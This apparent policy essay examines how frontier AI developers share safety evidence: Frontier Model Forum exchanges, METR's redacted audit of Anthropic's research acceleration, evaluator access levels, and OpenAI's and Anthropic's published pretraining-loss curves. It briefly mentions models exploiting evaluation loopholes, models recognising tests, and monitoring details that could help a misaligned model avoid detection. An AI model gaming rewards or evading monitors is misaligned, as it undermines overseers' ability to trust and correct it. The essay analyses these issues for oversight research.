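The industry's own channel for sharing safety information goes directly to rivals. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and "capabilities of concern". The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. This rule can stop a company from copying a technique, but not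 from inferring that the sender is ahead. In May 2026 the forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

Ding's reasoning implies that members would readily share information that reveals little about their progress but would hesitate to report a new dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared information in the categories the agreement covers. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and a rival could learn little from these about how advanced the sender's next model was. But the forum doesn't publish the exchanges, so members may also have shared more sensitive findings.

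Calls for a government channel continued after Anthropic's announcement. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an "AI threat fusion center". Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, described a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. Many details of the process remain confidential.

A coordinator needs companies' trust, and O'Brien, Ee and colleagues wanted one that no single party could unduly influence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the American agency that tests new AI models, would be an obvious candidate, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials, who belong to an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the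 US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the agency has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A company might reasonably wonder who would see its report, and the public would have little way of knowing whether anyone had acted on it.

### When secrecy makes restraint harder

Hiding news of progress from rivals can also do harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each race ahead or slow down. Safety research improves at a steady rate, and as the leading firm's technology moves further ahead of that research, the risk grows of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm may be willing to slow to the pace of safety research as long as the other does, and to race if it sees the other racing.

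That threat works less well if firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a firm that is racing. If rivals learn about a new model a year after its developer builds it, a firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of six months' full-speed work before anyone can respond. When the danger of a disaster is moderate, firms hold back only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is very low, they race however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they hold back even with a long delay.

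In Ding's model, lab B has its own schedule and no agreement to keep, so news of lab A's progress can only give it a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms are already holding back, and each needs to know that the other still is. A company could therefore have good reason to hide a dangerous discovery from its rivals in an open race, but to show them its progress once they have agreed to slow down. To show that progress, Fudenberg and Koh suggest an outside evaluator who works inside the company and tracks its unreleased models.

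## METR's review of Anthropic: evidence seen by an auditor but not published

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, access to records of its unreleased models. This was close to Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion of an evaluator inside the company. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR published its answer on 5 November, but without most of the evidence behind it.

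A developer's rivals would most like to read the records that best show how fast it is advancing, such as estimates of how much each new method has improved its models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, like information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

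Delayed disclosure matters more than usual when a model helps to build its successor, because by the time outsiders hear about the model, it may already have done much of the work on the next one. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that any oversight in this situation has to happen after the company makes an advance internally and before it discloses that advance to the public.

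### How METR measured progress

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the review. METR spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

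The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. METR could also include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each one by the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz says the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

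The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and METR was unsure how far it extends to less clearly defined work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

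METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI now accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

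### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. In return, METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a notice. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

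These terms were better for readers than those of an earlier review. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final version. Readers couldn't tell what, if anything, Anthropic had changed. In November, METR could tell readers which kinds of evidence were missing, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

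According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items are key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers have to trust METR where its published conclusions depend on these items.

| Question | What METR published | What it saw but could not publish |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | About twice as fast as before, with AECI scores as evidence | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
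| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | A majority, perhaps 80% | Its reasons for this judgment |
| Will anything stop progress from accelerating further? | It saw no bottleneck that would | Its details of the possible bottlenecks |
| How capable will the next models be? | No forecast | Anthropic's forecasts |

The commercial reason for these cuts is plausible. A rival that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic expected, and how much it had gained from better algorithms, could choose its own research with less effort. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents could operate without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Companies can discuss their controls on AI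 agents without revealing how they train better models, but it is harder to explain why research has sped up without revealing this.

The conclusion that Anthropic was accelerating was still clear in the redacted review. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much follows from that conclusion. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

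A model's capability depends on the amount of computing used to train it and on better methods, which produce more capability from the same computing. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, or three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

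Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a common economic model that weights the two equally, output rises with the square root of labour when computing stays the same, so doubling output takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

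A competitor can do the same calculation. In Ding's model, a rival may speed up after learning only that another lab is probably ahead, so removing the technical details would protect Anthropic's methods but wouldn't stop a rival from trying to catch up.

### What a reader can conclude

Removing evidence from an auditor's report has a different effect from omitting it from a company's own report. Suppose a company has ten pieces of evidence about its progress, seven indicating a large acceleration and three a small one. In its own report, it could publish only the three and mislead readers. If an auditor sees all ten and publishes a verdict, the company can remove the seven, but the verdict still takes them into account. The published evidence may then seem too weak to support the verdict. Mowshowitz interprets METR's assessment this way, as the part of the case that METR had permission to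 make public.

METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. METR also could not take account of records it never saw. One planned check was of how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

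A reader who can't inspect the evidence has to decide how reliable METR is. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled, and expects an auditor to judge such a question correctly 80% of the time. After METR's verdict, the reader should be 80% confident that progress has doubled. If a second auditor examined the same records and agreed, confidence would rise to 94%, since 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. But this assumes that the two auditors make mistakes independently. If they shared friends, methods or a source of free computing, the second verdict would add less.

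The assessment changed some people's minds. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Because METR's findings contradicted its expectations, the team is less likely to have seen only what it was looking for.

But Anthropic had reasons to welcome METR's finding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the company was preparing to sell shares to investors who might like rapid progress. The finding was embarrassing mainly because it did not fit well with what Anthropic had told the public in August.

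### What Anthropic had said about its own research

In its August risk report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software. It also said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite about the speedup. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

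METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". As with Meta's description of Maverick's rating, the public statement could be accurate but misleading. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety framework sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed that threshold.

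Anthropic had nevertheless disclosed a lot. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) praises the company's 186-page document for volunteering new and sometimes alarming information. It adds that this is reassuring only if Anthropic didn't leave out the worst of it without saying so. METR's review let readers check one such omission.

Anthropic also publishes its employees' estimates of the gain from AI. Cotra reports that staff now put it at about 12 times, compared with about four times in the March poll on Mythos Preview. These numbers are hard to interpret, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for better data, partly because people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An employee who uses AI to make five extra charts has produced more but may not have sped up the research.

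| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement about the pace of research or progress |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below two; more than two is plausible |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz reports it | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
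| 2 November | Anthropic's securities filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About twice the earlier rate, possibly 1.3 or 3 times |
| 10 November | Amended securities filing | Anthropic has met its threshold |

The August report compares research with and without AI, while METR compares progress after October 2025 with progress before it. In Cotra's summary of the framework, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

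Cotra thought METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Whether it had depends partly on how one counts. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. At the ends of METR's range, the same share would give 1.24 and 2.6 times. In its amended filing, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It therefore did not concede that it had already crossed the threshold in August.

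The filing was a registration statement, which a company must submit before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Investors who buy those shares can sue if the document contains a materially false or misleading statement, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. This makes a specific claim in a filing more credible than the same claim in a blog post.

But companies list many possible misfortunes in these filings, because a warning helps protect them legally if the misfortune happens. A careful developer and a careless one would both write that AI "may" soon accelerate their research. The amended statement is more informative, because in it Anthropic says it has met a published threshold. It came five days after METR's assessment, though the timing alone doesn't show that METR prompted it. Anthropic's lawyers also had another reason to update the wording,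 since courts have sometimes found that a company misled investors by describing something that had already happened as only a possibility.

### How independent METR is

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not threaten its finances. But it can't assess a company's unreleased models without the company's cooperation, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access.

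Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

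METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had known only what was in the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response.

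In both reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. This could mean that the models were safe and Anthropic had argued the case badly, or that METR felt free to criticise details but not to challenge the company's main conclusion. A verdict that a model was too dangerous to use would be better evidence of METR's independence, but METR has apparently not yet had reason to reach one.

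Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let people the company did not choose see the full evidence.

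### Whether a careless company would allow the same access

Suppose a company gains trust worth 5 units from a favourable or at least frank outside review, and loses 1 unit to staff time and the risk of leaks by giving the auditor access. A careful company comes out 4 units ahead. A careless company also suffers damage worth 6 units when the auditor publishes its findings, so it would end up 2 units worse off and should refuse. If the careless company could remove the auditor's verdict as well as the evidence, it would avoid most of that damage and agree to the review. The review therefore works as a signal only if METR is free to publish its conclusions.

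A company's right to decline requests weakens the signal. If a careless company could halve the damage, from 6 to 3, by refusing to answer awkward questions, it would gain 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, so it would invite an auditor too. Readers need to know what the company refused, as they do with the abandoned check on computing.

Several AI developers have now agreed to some outside review. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot study in early 2026, and six companies have since promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. Anthropic stood out in November for how much it showed METR, including data on pretraining, internal benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had also given METR's staff company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic could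 still require redactions. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis of the withheld records.

An auditor with access to several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

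### Levels of access for evaluators

Companies and evaluators often use terms like "deep access" without defining them. In a paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that would make such claims comparable.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
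| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | A significant rise in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they can examine the model's internals and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues treat the time evaluators get as a separate issue. Some evaluators get more than 20 business days, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute got less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with too little time may miss a dangerous capability or mistake a fault in the test for a weakness in the model.

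Two of METR's assessments of Anthropic show why a single level may not describe a review. For Mythos 5.1, METR could use the model for 10 business days and read its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and gave an interview. For the November assessment, METR had much more information and time but could not use the unreleased models. That was suitable for assessing the pace of research, which requires records covering many models. To find out whether one model could help build a biological weapon, METR would have needed to use it.

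Deeper access carries risks. With grey-box access, an evaluator can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its token probabilities. With white-box access, a dishonest evaluator could retrain the model for an attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run their analyses through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, and logging which files they open. Secure enclaves, which process data in protected hardware, might allow still deeper inspection without exposing secrets, but they currently require every party to be online at the same time, and related methods are too inefficient for very large models.

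### Disclosing how companies use their own models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is about what outsiders should learn about the models that companies use for their own research. It covers publicly available models too, if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its computer systems. A system card written for customers may contain little information about these uses.

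The proposed disclosures fall into four categories. Under capabilities, a company would report benchmark scores relevant to automating research and the share of its computing power that goes to internal models. Under usage, it would report what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. Under safety, it would describe its monitoring and how it tested whether a model could evade it. Under governance, it would report which uses it forbids and who can use the models.

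Publishing some of this information would help rivals. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to do the same. Details of its monitoring could help attackers or a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to auditors or regulators. For example, a company might publish the trend in its computing use and give a regulator the number of chip hours. It could also tell auditors immediately which public model an internal model came from, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

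They suggest updating the benchmark scores after each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A fixed schedule would stop a company from waiting for a flattering result, and readers would notice a missed report. SB 53 does not specify what large developers must disclose about internal uses in the risk summaries they send California each quarter.

A regulator may dislike what it reads even in a confidential report, so a company with poor practices has a reason to resist detailed reporting. It could make the same commercial arguments for secrecy as any other company. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues reply that a company benefits from discovering its poor practices before they cause an accident or lead to enforcement.

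## OpenAI and Anthropic publish their pretraining loss, 2026

On 22 November 2026, 17 days after METR published its redacted review of Anthropic, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which leading developers rarely share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) charted the figures from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to a model not yet released. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He also proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and stop at each one until they could monitor their models better.

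Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He said he was "responding in kind" by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

### How pretraining loss works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving like a helpful assistant. Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage.

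Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A tester shows the model part of a text, notes the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over all *n* tokens:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's chart shows the loss, also called log-perplexity.

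A loss also corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token, which is about 41% at a loss of 0.90 and about 50% at 0.70.

### What outsiders learned

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. For a model with a loss of 0.90, a year at the old rate raises the probability it typically assigns to the correct token from 41% to 42%, while a year at the new rate raises it to 48%.

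The disclosure also revealed how slowly the loss had fallen at first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Raschka, who had argued the year before that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, welcomed the first evidence from a company that keeps its models closed.

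The acceleration factor of 7.1 is uncertain because the later line is based on only a handful of models. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the chart might be an artefact of the measurement, since recent models train on more code and might have improved at code more than at other text. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible.

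Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to his main result. OpenAI's models might behave differently, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test on them.

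One advantage of using private code is that OpenAI could keep it out of the training data. Public text tends to end up there, and a model can memorise it and get a low loss without having become better at prediction. But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it kept the code out. Epoch AI faced the same trade-off when it kept the FrontierMath problems secret.

### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

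Anthropic also measured its loss on its own code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The heights depend partly on each company's tokenizer and partly on the code it used, since more repetitive code is easier to predict.

Suppose two models predict a text of 600 characters equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. One company's tokenizer splits the text into 120 tokens, so its loss is 1.0 per token. The other's splits it into 160 smaller pieces, so its loss is 0.75. If the industry agreed to stop at a loss of 0.8 per token, the second company would already have to stop and the first could continue, although their models are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models a loss of 0.2.

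Davidmanheim noticed this problem on the day OpenAI published its chart (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokenizers would be easy. Ivanov made such an adjustment for open models.

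A change of tokenizer could also distort OpenAI's own curve. The company switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.90 on the new scale would have been about 0.87 on the old one. The switch would then have hidden more than a year's progress at the old rate. The early part of the curve would be too flat and METR's factor of seven too high, but the steep fall in 2026 would remain.

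### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" as their loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what these will be. He also expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a passage that Davidmanheim reproduces, Pachocki suggests that developers commit to stopping at a first limit until they have achieved something specific, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

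A limit in that range could soon affect OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876. At METR's faster rate, loss would fall from 0.876 to 0.70 in about 13 months, and OpenAI has released better models since GPT-5.5.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies' figures are hard to compare. Pretraining loss does not show which dangerous tasks a model can do, whereas a test of hacking or biology might. It also misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

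The last weakness comes from the unpredictability of real text. OpenAI's 2023 formula for GPT-4's loss included a floor, *c*, that more computing could not lower. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the loss that can still be removed. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes only an eighth. Developers choosing a limit would not know where the floor was.

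### Kaplan's objections

The first of Kaplan's three objections is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives his figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's AECI scores. The last column of the table adds the same models' scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score | Epoch's capability score |
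|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130, depending on the version |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5's loss is lower than o3's by more than a year of progress at OpenAI's old rate, yet it scores 12 points lower. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic had an interest in the results of these comparisons, but Epoch's scores for the OpenAI models are within three points of Anthropic's.

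Epoch also found that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration began at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss didn't start falling faster until 2026, so anyone who watched only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration.

Loss can be misleading even when both models being compared have not yet had reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose each of ten tokens has two possible values. One model always gives the correct value a probability of 55%, so its best guess is right every time, but its loss is 0.60. Another gives the correct value 95% on nine tokens and 10% on the last. It gets the last token wrong, but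 its loss is only 0.28 because it is confident about the others.

Kaplan also objects that a company can change its reported loss by adjusting its training set-up or the format of the test. His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not measure and which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may earn them in ways its developer did not intend, as models already do when they exploit loopholes in evaluations.

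Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used loss and release date to predict the scores on Epoch's index of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the pace of improvement. It would slow progress less if companies moved researchers and computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

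### How a company could get around a limit

A company that publishes a benchmark score wants it to look as good as possible. Under a limit on how low a model's loss is allowed to be, a company near the limit would instead want its loss to look high. Any company could do this by deliberately making its model predict worse on the test, which is easier than making it predict well.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, so a company might instead train the model to give each Z a probability of one in a million. Each Z would then add 13.8 to the total loss. If one token in a hundred contained a Z, a model with a true loss of 0.75 would appear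 to have a loss of 0.88. The difference equals about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

To catch subtler versions, auditors would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether it had hidden abilities. They would also have to decide what counts as cheating, because a company might have good reasons to use an unusual tokenizer, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if that raised its reported loss.

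The limit also would not stop researchers from improving their methods while it was in force. If a year's unused improvements were enough to cut the loss by 0.156, lifting the limit would allow that whole fall in a single training run. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them without any limit. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They note that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates one, and would prefer a version that also restricts the search for better pretraining methods.

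They would support the proposal even without that change, as long as a reasonable third party judged whether companies complied. They think a temporary delay is still useful, and that developers could amend a flawed standard after adopting it. But they also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build more capable models despite the limit.

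Commenters on Davidmanheim's post were more divided. Zach Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily raise their loss while barely reducing the abilities that matter, and preferred to limit computing directly. Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be inadequate.

Kaplan wants to track general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. As Rosenstock argued, a company would find it harder to manipulate several measures than one. But a limit based on several measures needs a rule for combining them, and each additional measure gives companies more to argue about.

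### What Anthropic revealed about computing

Neither curve shows how much computing power each model took to train. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training operations on the horizontal axis. Outsiders could then tell how much of the drop in loss came from more computing power and how much from better methods.

凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a post that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote at about the same time as Kaplan's article. McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. These included some that advanced the frontier. He added that people tend to overestimate this number.

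For comparison, a standard rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter in use per token of training text. By that rule, DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. McCandlish's ceiling is 30 times higher, which leaves a wide range of possible values. The statement also refers to "most" models without naming any.

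The number is also the threshold in California's SB 53, so some of the most capable models may escape that law's reporting duty. But the law also counts reinforcement learning and other training after the original run, and McCandlish's figure may not include everything the law counts. Anthropic publishes system cards for its new models regardless, but a less forthcoming developer whose models fell below the threshold might publish nothing.

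The statement could encourage a competitor with fewer chips, since it suggests that a company can build a leading model with less computing than many people thought, though it does not reveal how. It also gives governments a reason to reconsider rules based on computing alone. A METR employee, writing personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, preferred perplexity to computing as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same computing.

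### What each company gave away and gained

Both companies revealed how quickly they were advancing, but not their most valuable secrets, because rivals cannot copy a training method from a loss figure. OpenAI included one unreleased model and Anthropic included three, dated August, September and November 2026, though either company could have published a curve without them. 凤凰网 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

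It's hard to say how much the disclosures hurt the companies. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration", and Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". But the METR employee quoted in support of that remark praised the data's value to the public and didn't mention any loss to OpenAI. The main harm would come if the curves led competitors to try to catch up, and it's too early to know whether they have.

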